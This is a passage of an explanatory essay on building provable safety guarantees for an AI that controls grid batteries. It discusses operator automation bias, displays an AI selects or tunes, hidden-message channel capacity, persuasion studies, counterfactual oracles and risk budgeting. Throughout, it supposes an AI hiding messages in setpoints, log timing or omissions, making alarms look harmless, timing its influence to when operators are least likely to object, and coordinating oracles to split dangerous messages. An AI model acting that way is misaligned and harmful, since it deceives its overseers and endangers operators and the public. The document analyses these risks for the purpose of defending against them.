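An AI that advises the operator adds another difficulty, because operators are prone to automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar error of omission with much simpler software.

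An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, shows how strongly wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, which tripled their error rate. Real equipment may be wrong less often, which would give its users less reason for caution.

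Other experiments found smaller effects. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If an operator can accept the AI's advice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the company should expect the operator to accept more wrong advice.

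Training or professional experience may help people reject wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks with AI advice. On easy tasks where the advice was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The margin of error is wide, with the reduction in odds ranging from roughly 20% to 80%.

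The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that experiments on the public exaggerate automation bias. It found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas many of the nine had used online workers with little reason to check the advice carefully. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, which is a reason not to rely too much on this pattern. A company that wants to count on its operators has to measure how they respond to wrong advice about its own batteries.

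There is less evidence from control rooms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, asked 47 people to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI advice and some without. The advice improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is inconsistent about whether the advice also made people more aware of what the plant was doing, since the abstract reports that it did but the introduction warns that it might reduce awareness and lead to over-reliance on the system. A company could see good results in such a trial and still not know how its operators would cope when the AI was wrong or unavailable.

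*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that some studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, as might be expected when they have less time to check it, while others found they relied on it less. In the battery example, either response could be dangerous, because the operator has five and a half minutes and the advice may be right or wrong.

Advice doesn't always save time. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, found that pilots made decisions no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous help in following the situation, and tended to be slower. But the benefit of continuous help was sensitive to the disruption when a normal flight became abnormal, which is also when a handover happens.

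### Whether explanations help

Explanations of AI advice, which could help operators see faulty reasoning and reject wrong advice, have had mostly disappointing results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they did only a little better than people given the advice alone. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

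Haag measured overall performance, which can hide a safety problem. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, their average score may hardly change while their worst errors become more common. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were right. Teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations didn't significantly protect people from wrong advice either.

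According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, an operator who is told "Battery 17 is safe because its coolant is flowing at 20 litres a minute" can look at a flow meter, provided the AI can't write to that meter. If the explanation were instead that the battery's temperature pattern resembles 900 earlier cases, the operator would have nothing to check in five minutes. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, but it takes some of the available time.

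Practice with feedback might help more than explanations. A meta-analysis found that people and AI together did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the meta-analysis's pessimistic conclusion, attributing it to too little attention to human learning. The argument is plausible for radiologists, who see many cases a day, but battery operators may face a real emergency once in a career and would have to learn from drills.

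European law takes a softer approach, requiring providers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Awareness is useful, but it doesn't provide the measured success rate that a safety case needs.

### Honest, selected and tuned displays

A display can mislead an operator in three ways, each with a different remedy.

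Accurate displays can still mislead. On the 737 MAX, the alert that the two airspeed readings disagreed was true, but it identified a symptom instead of the cause. Similarly, French investigators found that successive failure messages hadn't helped the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, to realise that the airspeed probes were blocked. The remedy is to test the display with real operators, starting each test from the underlying fault so that every resulting alarm appears. A more capable AI doesn't make an accurate display more misleading unless it can cause the faults.

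An AI that selects what the display shows can mislead the operator even if everything it shows is true. If the screen has room for five of the 40 batteries, the AI can choose among 658,008 sets and could leave out an overheating battery. This kind of selection is already in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a grid control room that offers operators plans for relieving overloaded lines. The operators decide which plan to carry out, but the tool influences which plans they consider. For the battery screen, the company can replace the AI's choice with a fixed rule, such as showing the five hottest batteries according to the separate thermometers. No simple rule can replace a tool that invents plans, so its output needs the same precautions as a plan that someone must approve before operation.

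Displays tuned on operators' reactions are the most worrying, for the same reason as planners trained on approval. Suppose operators disconnected batteries 20 times last month, 18 of them unnecessarily. If engineers reward an AI for reducing disconnections, it can learn to prevent the 18 false alarms, or it can learn to make all 20 situations look harmless. Until a battery burns, the second approach scores better because it also eliminates the two necessary disconnections.

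Abbas and colleagues used records of what participants did to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, how well they would handle a fault. They propose adapting the system's help to the operator's state, which could benefit someone overwhelmed by alarms. However, a badly trained system could use the same predictions to identify when an operator was least likely to object. A company that wants adaptive help should choose the adaptations by how often operators deal correctly with planted faults, and finalise them before the system goes into use. It should also keep records of operators' reactions out of the controller's training data.

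### Removing the display, or removing the operator's power to do harm

The company could avoid all three problems by removing the display. The AI could then no longer influence the operator's beliefs through the screen, but nobody would see smoke on a camera, notice floodwater around battery 12 or spot a fault that the engineers left out of the model. Most of the information that could have prevented the 2003 blackout came from people and instruments outside the system that failed.

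However, keeping the operator can increase the risk of a power cut. Suppose the automatic system would cause a power cut once in 10,000 years, and the operator would prevent 85% of those. If the operator also causes a power cut once in 1,000 years by disconnecting healthy batteries after false alarms, they add almost 12 times as much risk as they remove. As the automatic system becomes more reliable, it gets harder for an operator who can disconnect batteries to make it safer.

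It is often better to keep the display and limit what the operator can do. Instead of a switch that cuts off a battery instantly, the operator could have a button that starts a verified shutdown, which reduces the battery's power gradually while other sources take over. The set R of possible responses then includes pressing the button at any moment, for any battery, any number of times, or never pressing it. If the verifier can prove the guarantee for all of these, no display can lead the operator to break it with the button. The operator can still make the system safer by noticing something the model leaves out.

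Some capacity is lost because other sources must always be ready to replace any battery the operator might shut down, including all 40 at once if the operator has 40 buttons. The company could link the buttons so that only a few batteries can shut down at the same time, but a real emergency might affect more. A misleading display might also prompt the operator to phone an engineer and recommend a software change, which the button's guarantee doesn't cover.

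### Independent sensors and fixed alarm rules

Operators can use a display to check on the AI only if the displayed readings come from somewhere the AI can't write to. The company can connect the separate thermometers to the screen through their own wiring and a small program that engineers can read in full. This setup passes the more flexible noninterference test. The AI can still change the readings by charging the batteries, but it can't report 44 degrees when the cells are at 49.

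A display that is independent of the AI must also show the information operators need. In 2003, the few charts connected directly to the grid kept working all afternoon, but they mostly showed its frequency, which was of little use to the operators. The company should make sure that an independent instrument measures each harm in the specification. Backup equipment must also be unaffected by the original fault. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it had taken over the stalled alarm program.

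With two thermometers, the operator can see when they disagree but not which one is right. A third allows a majority vote. If each has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous false reading in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%. The real figure is probably higher, because three thermometers from the same batch may share a defect. A designer with only two can make the system safe by having any disagreement trigger the fallback, so nobody has to guess which reading is right.

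People should write the alarm rules before the system starts and keep the AI from changing them. If the only alarm sounds above 46 degrees, the AI could still hold a battery at 45.9 all day, which might shorten the cells' life without alerting anyone. A second alarm could sound when a battery stays above 44 degrees for an hour. The AI could also set off many alarms at once by heating several batteries together, so the rules should set which alarm the operator sees first and how the operator should respond to it.

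The NTSB recommended something similar for aircraft, calling for diagnostic tools that point pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts come on. Such a tool has to infer the cause from the symptoms, which is harder than ranking batteries by temperature, so designers may be tempted to use a learned model. The AI would then once again choose what the display shows, when the operator has the least time to question it.

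### Backup controllers that need no operator

An automatic backup controller can remove the handover assumption for faults that a simple device can detect. For the stuck thermometer, the company could add a relay that disconnects a battery when an independent thermometer reads above 46 degrees. Suppose the relay checks once a minute and takes up to another minute to act. The worst case begins with the cells at exactly 46 degrees, which doesn't trigger the relay. Even with dust blocking the fans and the battery charging at 40 kilowatts, the model gives 47.8 degrees after one minute and 49.5 after two. The relay then stops the charging, and the cells begin to cool without reaching 50.

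This argument depends on the relay, its thermometer and a few facts about how fast the cells heat up, all of which engineers can test as often as they like. It needs no model of the operator, and it holds even if the AI doesn't cooperate, as long as the AI can't send commands to the relay or change its threshold.

A backup can also cause harm. Forty relays opening together on a hot evening could cause a power cut, so the verifier has to check them against the whole specification, including the ban on power cuts. MCAS showed the danger of letting an automatic safety function override people while relying on a single sensor. The backup should therefore use more than one thermometer, and its action should be safe even when unnecessary.

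Someone also has to decide when to reconnect the battery. The flight data from Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suggest that the crew restored power to the stabiliser motor shortly before the crash, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. A relay that stays open until the independent thermometers have read below 40 degrees for an hour would prevent an operator from reconnecting a hot battery. The controller's thermometer could still be stuck, so the relay should also stay open until the controller's readings agree with the independent ones.

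Backups work best when a machine can reach a safe state by itself. A disconnected battery can usually cool down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway tunnel creates a new danger. When a machine has no safe state it can reach alone, designers are more likely to hand control to a person. If no backup can keep the machine safe long enough for a slow or confused operator to respond, the guarantee must include a tested model of how that person will respond.

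## Bounding the remaining influence and adding up the guarantee

Some paths to people remain after the company has cut or fixed everything it can. Technicians still read logs, the approver sees a verdict on each plan, and operators watch temperatures that depend on what the AI does. A designer can limit how much information such a path carries, or train the AI so that it has no reason to influence anyone. To combine these paths with the risks from the machinery into a single figure, the company also needs probabilities of harm, which neither method provides.

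### Channel capacity

When an AI can pick any of k equally acceptable outputs, its choice can carry up to log₂ k bits of information. For example, a choice among 16 outputs can carry up to four bits, because 2⁴ = 16. Engineers call this maximum the channel's capacity.

Suppose the verifier would accept any of 16 charging rates for each battery at each step, and all of them would serve the grid equally well. Each choice can then carry 4 bits. The controller sends 40 batteries a setpoint 288 times a day, so its choices can carry 40 × 288 × 4 = 46,080 bits a day, or 5,760 bytes. At one byte per character, that is about a thousand words of English. This capacity doesn't matter while only the power converters receive the setpoints, but an engineer who reads the log could receive up to that much information. The actual amount may be far lower, since a controller whose objective doesn't involve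 engineers sends them no message, and an engineer who skims the log takes in very little of it.

The company can lower the limit without changing how the batteries run. If the log keeps only one daily energy total per battery, rounded to 16 levels, it carries at most 160 bits a day. Unless a separate clock decides when entries are written, the controller can also send log₂ 60, or almost six, more bits per entry by choosing the second within a minute at which the entry appears.

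Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a more thorough remedy, which is to require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it one bit of influence.

Few practical problems have a unique solution, and in a forum comment Dalrymple suggested three ways to handle those that don't. If the solutions differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of a list, a program can convert them all to a standard form. If that is too hard, users could ask the system for its next action without seeing the whole solution. Failing that, a designer could prove an upper limit on the number of solutions that behave differently. Dalrymple thought that perhaps two bits a day of hidden messages to people, insecure computers or DNA synthesis would be tolerable, and the battery company's full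 log allows 23,040 times as much.

A standard form would work well for the 16 charging rates, because a simple program could replace whichever rate the AI chose with the lowest one in the set. This depends on the rates being equally good. If one rate saved energy and another made the cells last longer, choosing between them would be part of the job the company bought the AI for.

Where a real choice remains, Dalrymple hoped to make the AI sample fairly from the acceptable solutions and to limit how far it can depart from fair sampling. The usual measure of this departure is

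D = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)),

where q(x) is the probability of solution x under fair sampling and p(x) is its probability under the AI's actual sampling. If the AI samples fairly, D is zero. If D stays below some limit whatever the AI is trying to convey, its choices can't carry more than that many bits on average.

Small biases add up over many setpoints. A fair controller would pick each of the 16 rates one time in 16. If a controller picked one rate one time in eight and the others equally often among themselves, D would be only about 0.038 bits per setpoint, but that comes to about 437 bits a day over 11,520 setpoints. Another participant in the discussion expected smaller leaks to take more computation to rule out, so a designer might be able to rule out a leak of a gigabyte but not a much smaller one.

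### Dalrymple and Collman on hidden messages

Dalrymple raised the problem when he proposed to Collman that very capable AI should influence minds only by achieving agreed goals. He conceded that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and still correctly prove that the design met its safety specification. He hoped to reduce this risk by training with a generative flow network objective, which teaches a network to sample many good solutions in proportion to a score instead of searching for the single best one. He expected such training to penalise needlessly complex designs, as well as an AI that favoured some designs over others of equal complexity. He thought enough of this training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

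Collman wasn't persuaded, because an AI can manipulate people by leaving things out, which needn't make its output more complex. He wondered whether the penalty on biased sampling was meant to cover this, but couldn't see how it would amount to more than "a hand-waving argument". He wrote that manipulating people without adding much complexity is presumably very hard, but that systems at that level would be capable of many very hard things. He was sceptical of any claim that reducing one simple quantity makes an AI safe, unless the reduction is so extreme that the AI does nothing useful.

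Collman's point about omission seems right, and a penalty on complexity could make the problem worse. If the AI writes a daily report and may mention or leave out each of ten minor faults, the choice carries ten bits, and the simplest report mentions none of them. Fair sampling would stop the AI from always choosing that report, but an engineer doesn't want a random selection of faults either. The specification should require the AI to report all ten, so that a report with an omission is no longer acceptable. This requirement can only cover faults that somebody has thought to list.

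He also pointed out that these penalties would remove some helpful behaviour. An AI that can help in ways nobody considered beforehand can probably also do harm in such ways. Confining the AI's outputs means accepting this loss, since a controller that can only set charging rates cannot send the company a useful warning about something else.

Dalrymple wanted to fund an experiment on hidden messages by the end of 2025, modelled on the "sleeper agents" research, which deliberately trained a model to misbehave and then tested whether safety methods removed the behaviour. It is unclear whether anyone ran it. By late that November, ARIA (2025) had dropped the machine-learning area, where such work would probably have fitted best. Collman thought the experiment a good idea, but noted that a good result would show only that nobody had yet found a way the method was unsafe, which is less than a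 guarantee.

### Are people safe from short messages?

A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology cautious enough for a proof. Another participant suggested a very short model, which assumes that people are psychologically safe from any message of fewer than N bits. If each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, and people use it no more than N times in total, the verifier needs no other facts about psychology.

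The same participant listed several difficulties:

- Nobody knows a good value for N.
- A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, so each period needs its own limit.
- An AI may reveal information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
- The limit has to cover all AIs together, unless someone can prove that they don't coordinate.
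- People's surroundings also affect their minds, so their physical safety needs separate verification.

A more basic problem is that the number of bits in a message doesn't limit what people do when they receive it. If an engineer will start an untested controller when a light turns green, the AI needs only one bit to cause a fire. The danger comes from the controller, which may contain millions of numbers, and the green light only lets it run.

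Capacity can still bound harm if the designer knows how dangerous random messages would be. Let q be the probability of harm if coin tosses decided every bit, and let b be the number of bits. There are 2ᵇ possible messages, and coin tosses would produce the most dangerous one with probability 1/2ᵇ. If that message leads to harm with probability h, then q must be at least h/2ᵇ, and therefore

h ≤ 2ᵇ × q.

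So each extra bit at most doubles the risk. The table applies this to some invented cases.

| What the bits decide | Risk if coin tosses decided | Bits | Highest risk if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a controller that will certainly cause a fire runs | 1 in 2 | 1 | Certainty |
| Which of two verified schedules runs | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers to an engineer | 1 in a billion | 20 | About 1 in 1,000 |
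| Thirty yes-or-no answers to an engineer | 1 in a billion | 30 | No useful limit |

So no single N is right for people in general. Even one bit is too many in the first row, while 20 bits may be tolerable in the third. The designer has to know q, which requires a model of human responses when the danger comes from how a person reacts to the answers. The second row needs no such model because the verifier has checked both schedules, so the company knows the risk whichever one runs. The daily verdict on the battery plan conveys 365 bits a year, too many for the formula to give a useful limit, so the guarantee still depends on the verifier having checked both the plan and the fallback.

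Safe answers can also be dangerous in combination. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, which are AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. One of its designs limits an oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. In one example, five bits is the longest message anyone trusts, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the rest. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations, and the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message.

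Their remedy is to check and score each answer before asking for the next, and to train each oracle to maximize only the score for its current answer. This suits a question that breaks into parts people can check one at a time. A battery schedule is harder to split this way, because whether the morning's charging was sensible depends on what happens in the evening.

### What persuasion experiments show

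Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much a given amount of text influences people. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, discussed earlier, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A fixed 200-word message, tested separately, moved opinion by roughly 7 percentage points relative to a control group. Compared with a message from the same model, a conversation moved opinion 41% more for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

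At six bytes per word, a 200-word message takes about 1,200 bytes, so the battery company's full log has room for nearly five of them a day. The log's capacity therefore isn't negligible compared with messages that have measurable effects. This doesn't show that the log could shift an engineer's opinion by 7 points, because the participants read ordinary prose and the engineer would see a column of charging rates.

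Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, because they tested what happens when an AI has to write less. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and prepared in advance, yet the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

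The researchers then limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' replies. Its average reply fell from 294 words, written almost instantly, to 55 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. The AI's advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, but it still moved opinion by almost 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limits. The AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900, so cutting its text by about 80% reduced the effect by only about 30%. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

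The limits' effect fairly clearly came from cutting the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the different groups of people and AIs, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinion moved. Accuracy mattered much less, and people were poor at noticing false claims. A cap on volume therefore reduces what seems to be the AI's main advantage. In the 2025 study, telling the AI about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

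Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, at first seemed to find a larger role for personal information. They assigned 900 people to short debates against either a human or GPT-4, on topics that people had weak, moderate or strong opinions about. Some of the opponents had demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information and the two sides weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But *Author Correction* (2026) reported a miscalculation in the comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information. The information increased the odds of agreement by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%), so it may have had no effect. The study still shows that GPT-4 can argue well with strangers, but it is weak evidence that knowing about them makes GPT-4 more dangerous.

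Persuasion can also change what people do. In one of the 2026 experiments, a conversation with the AI led people to give a charity an average of 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, typically ten months later. Even a brief effect matters in a control room, because an operator who is persuaded for five minutes can disconnect a battery in that time.

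We can't determine a safe value of N from these results. The shortest texts in these experiments were replies of about 50 words, in conversations of several hundred words, and nobody tested ten bits or a single green light. Extrapolating from 350 words to one bit would be a guess, particularly since the effect fell much more slowly than the amount of text.

Averages are also the wrong measure for a guarantee, because a message might leave almost everyone's opinion unchanged and still make one reader in 10,000 do something dangerous. Even if none of the 76,977 participants in the 2025 study had done anything dangerous, that would show with 95% confidence only that the risk per person was below about one in 26,000 for those messages and models.

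The experiments also don't set a limit on how persuasive stronger AI could be. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that larger models gained less and less when each wrote a single 200-word message. That could reflect a ceiling on what 200 words can do, but the study notes that larger models may have persuasive abilities that such a short text didn't bring out, and that developers probably hadn't optimised the leading models for persuasion. For a guarantee, the company would have to assume that a stronger system might be more persuasive.

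### The counterfactual oracle

If nobody can say how much a message might influence its readers, it would help if the AI had no reason to influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, aims to remove that reason by scoring the AI only on answers that nobody reads.

The battery company could use one to forecast tomorrow's peak demand:

1. The oracle produces a forecast.
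2. A lottery that the oracle can't influence selects one day in a hundred.
3. On a selected day, a machine locks the forecast away unread, waits for the meter reading and scores the forecast against it.
4. On every other day, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

Let F be the actual demand and o the forecast, and let I be 1 if the machine locks the forecast away and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

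R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation. An example is −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because on any day when there are readers the score is zero. The oracle does best by forecasting what demand will be if nobody sees the forecast.

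Armstrong and O'Rourke show the difference with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network that predicts their profits. When people read a prediction, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicts 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones.

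An oracle scored on the predictions people read could instead predict 10.5 for the same company. The profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The oracle would score perfectly by changing the outcome to match its answer, which the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do.

Forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them are most useful as warnings. If the oracle forecasts a 10 MW shortage and the company prevents it by charging the batteries, the forecast still helped. An oracle scored on whether its published forecasts came true could do better by avoiding warnings that people would act on.

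The design assumes that the scoring machine is impossible to manipulate and that the oracle cares only about the present forecast, not later ones. It also assumes that the company won't ask a second oracle when the first answer is locked away. If it did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's forecast, and the two could again influence events through each other's answers. Finally, the argument treats the oracle as an agent that pursues its reward, but a trained network might have learned some other aim that didn't show in its training score.

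The oracle would also receive far too few scores to learn from. With one forecast a day and one in a hundred locked away, it would get three or four a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer goes unread only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so the company never has to lock away a real forecast. The oracle's answers would then depend on how well that model describes a world in which they go unread.

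Even if every assumption holds, an honest forecast still affects the person who reads it. An operator who sees "10 MW short" might panic and disconnect a district that would have been fine. This would violate the specification, which forbids power cuts even when the AI didn't intend them. The counterfactual oracle removes a motive for choosing dangerous messages, but the company still has to work out how people respond to ordinary ones.

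### LawZero's disinterested predictor

Old demand records resemble locked-away forecasts in that a new predictor's answers can't have influenced them. LawZero, an AI safety non-profit led by Yoshua Bengio, builds on this idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train an AI that has no preferences about the effects of its predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead assume that the oracle wants to escape, and arrange its rewards so that trying is pointless.

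The design starts with a program that rewrites most of the training text as a record of who said what, so that "the battery is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote in May that the battery is safe". The predictor treats whether the battery is safe as a separate, unknown fact and estimates its probability from all the evidence. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, including their goals and their attempts to persuade.

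Training then moves the predictor towards the probabilities Bayes' rule would give for this fixed dataset. Nothing that happens after deployment may reward the predictor or help engineers choose between versions of it. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours an answer because of those effects. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

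A predictor trained in this way could still turn out dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on that probability:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability of ending up with one would be at most one in a million.

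R should be small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fitted together, and few possible predictors would do that by accident. C should be small because nothing in training rewards the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Both arguments are plausible, but the billion and the thousand above are invented, and a company would need defensible figures for its own predictor before it could use the bound in a calculation.

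The bound is also a poor fit for the battery company's risks. It concerns harms that are unlikely to result from a single wrong prediction, but one wrong answer to "is battery 17 cool enough to touch?" can lead to a technician being burned. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also exclude misuse and systems in which several such predictors interact. They measure danger by what the data give reason to expect, which may differ from what will happen. The paper sets out what the data-rewriting program must achieve but doesn't provide a finished program.

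Consequence-invariance is still a useful rule for the company's other models, and an auditor can check much of it by inspecting the training inputs. It would forbid choosing between versions of the display software by how rarely operators object. The rule is harder to keep over several years. The design allows later training runs to include records of what happened after earlier predictions, as ordinary observations. If managers also replace any predictor whose forecasts cause trouble, they are selecting on consequences again, even though each individual training run follows the rule.

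### Adding up the guarantee

A simple rule from probability theory, the union bound, combines the separate risks. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their individual chances. For the batteries,

P(harm) ≤ P(certified failure) + P(world-model error) + P(harm through channel 1) + P(harm through channel 2) + …

with one term for every path on the company's list that still reaches a person. Certified failure is the risk that the proof itself allows. The rule holds even if the risks are related, so the company needn't show that a heatwave which confuses the world model won't also confuse the operator. The price is that the sum may overstate the total.

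The world model comes first because its term may be much larger than the others. The controller takes 288 steps a day, or 105,120 a year. If the model goes wrong with a probability of at most one in a million per step, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁵¹²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The company can therefore be about 90% confident that the model holds for the whole year. The union bound gives nearly the same answer, a risk of up to 10.5%. The one in 100,000 chance of overheating that a certificate allows adds almost nothing to this risk.

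To bring the model's share down to 0.1% a year, the error rate would have to be below about one in 105 million per step. The company can't establish such a low rate by observation alone. To be 95% confident of a rate below even one in a million, it would need around three million steps without an error, which would take more than 28 years. For one in 105 million, it would need about 3,000 years. The company therefore has to establish the rate by testing the model's parts and using margins wide enough to cover their errors.

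A runtime monitor can reduce this term. Suppose tests show that it catches 99% of model errors in time and switches to a fallback that doesn't depend on the faulty part of the model. The model's contribution then falls from 10.51% to about 0.11%. With invented but not unreasonable figures for the rest, the sum looks like this:

| Source of harm | Highest chance per year | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
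| Certified failure | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| World-model error | 10.51% | 0.11% |
| Approver acts on a plan in a way the proof doesn't cover | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Operator acts on the display in a way the proof doesn't cover | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Households respond to prices in a way the proof doesn't cover | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| **Total** | **10.69%** | **0.29%** |

The figures in the three rows about people are small because they include only what the verified schedules, the shutdown button and the reserve do not cover, such as an operator talking an engineer into raising a temperature limit. The company still needs evidence for these figures from drills, planted faults and records of price rises.

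Now suppose the controller can also write free text in the maintenance log, and technicians sometimes change cooling settings because of what they read there. Nobody has measured how often a misleading entry would lead to a fire. The persuasion experiments don't provide a figure, and the log's capacity doesn't either, because one sentence may be enough. The only limit the company can defend for this path is 100%, which makes the limit on the total 100% as well. The real risk may be tiny, but the company can't claim it is below 0.29% or any other number. Improving the certificate, the world model or the monitor won't change this.

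Leaving the row blank would be worse, because a buyer would assume the 0.29% covers everything. The same is true of a path nobody has found, such as the fifteenth one that the two teams' lists suggested.

The company could remove the free-text field, or replace it with a short list of fixed messages and test how technicians respond to each. If it wants to keep the field, it can guarantee that the chance of a fire, a shock or a power cut is at most 0.29% a year, provided that nobody changes a setting because of what the AI wrote in the log and that the list of paths is complete. The first condition is an assumption about how people behave, so the buyer should ask what enforces it. A lock on the cooling settings would enforce it much better than a line in the technicians' manual.
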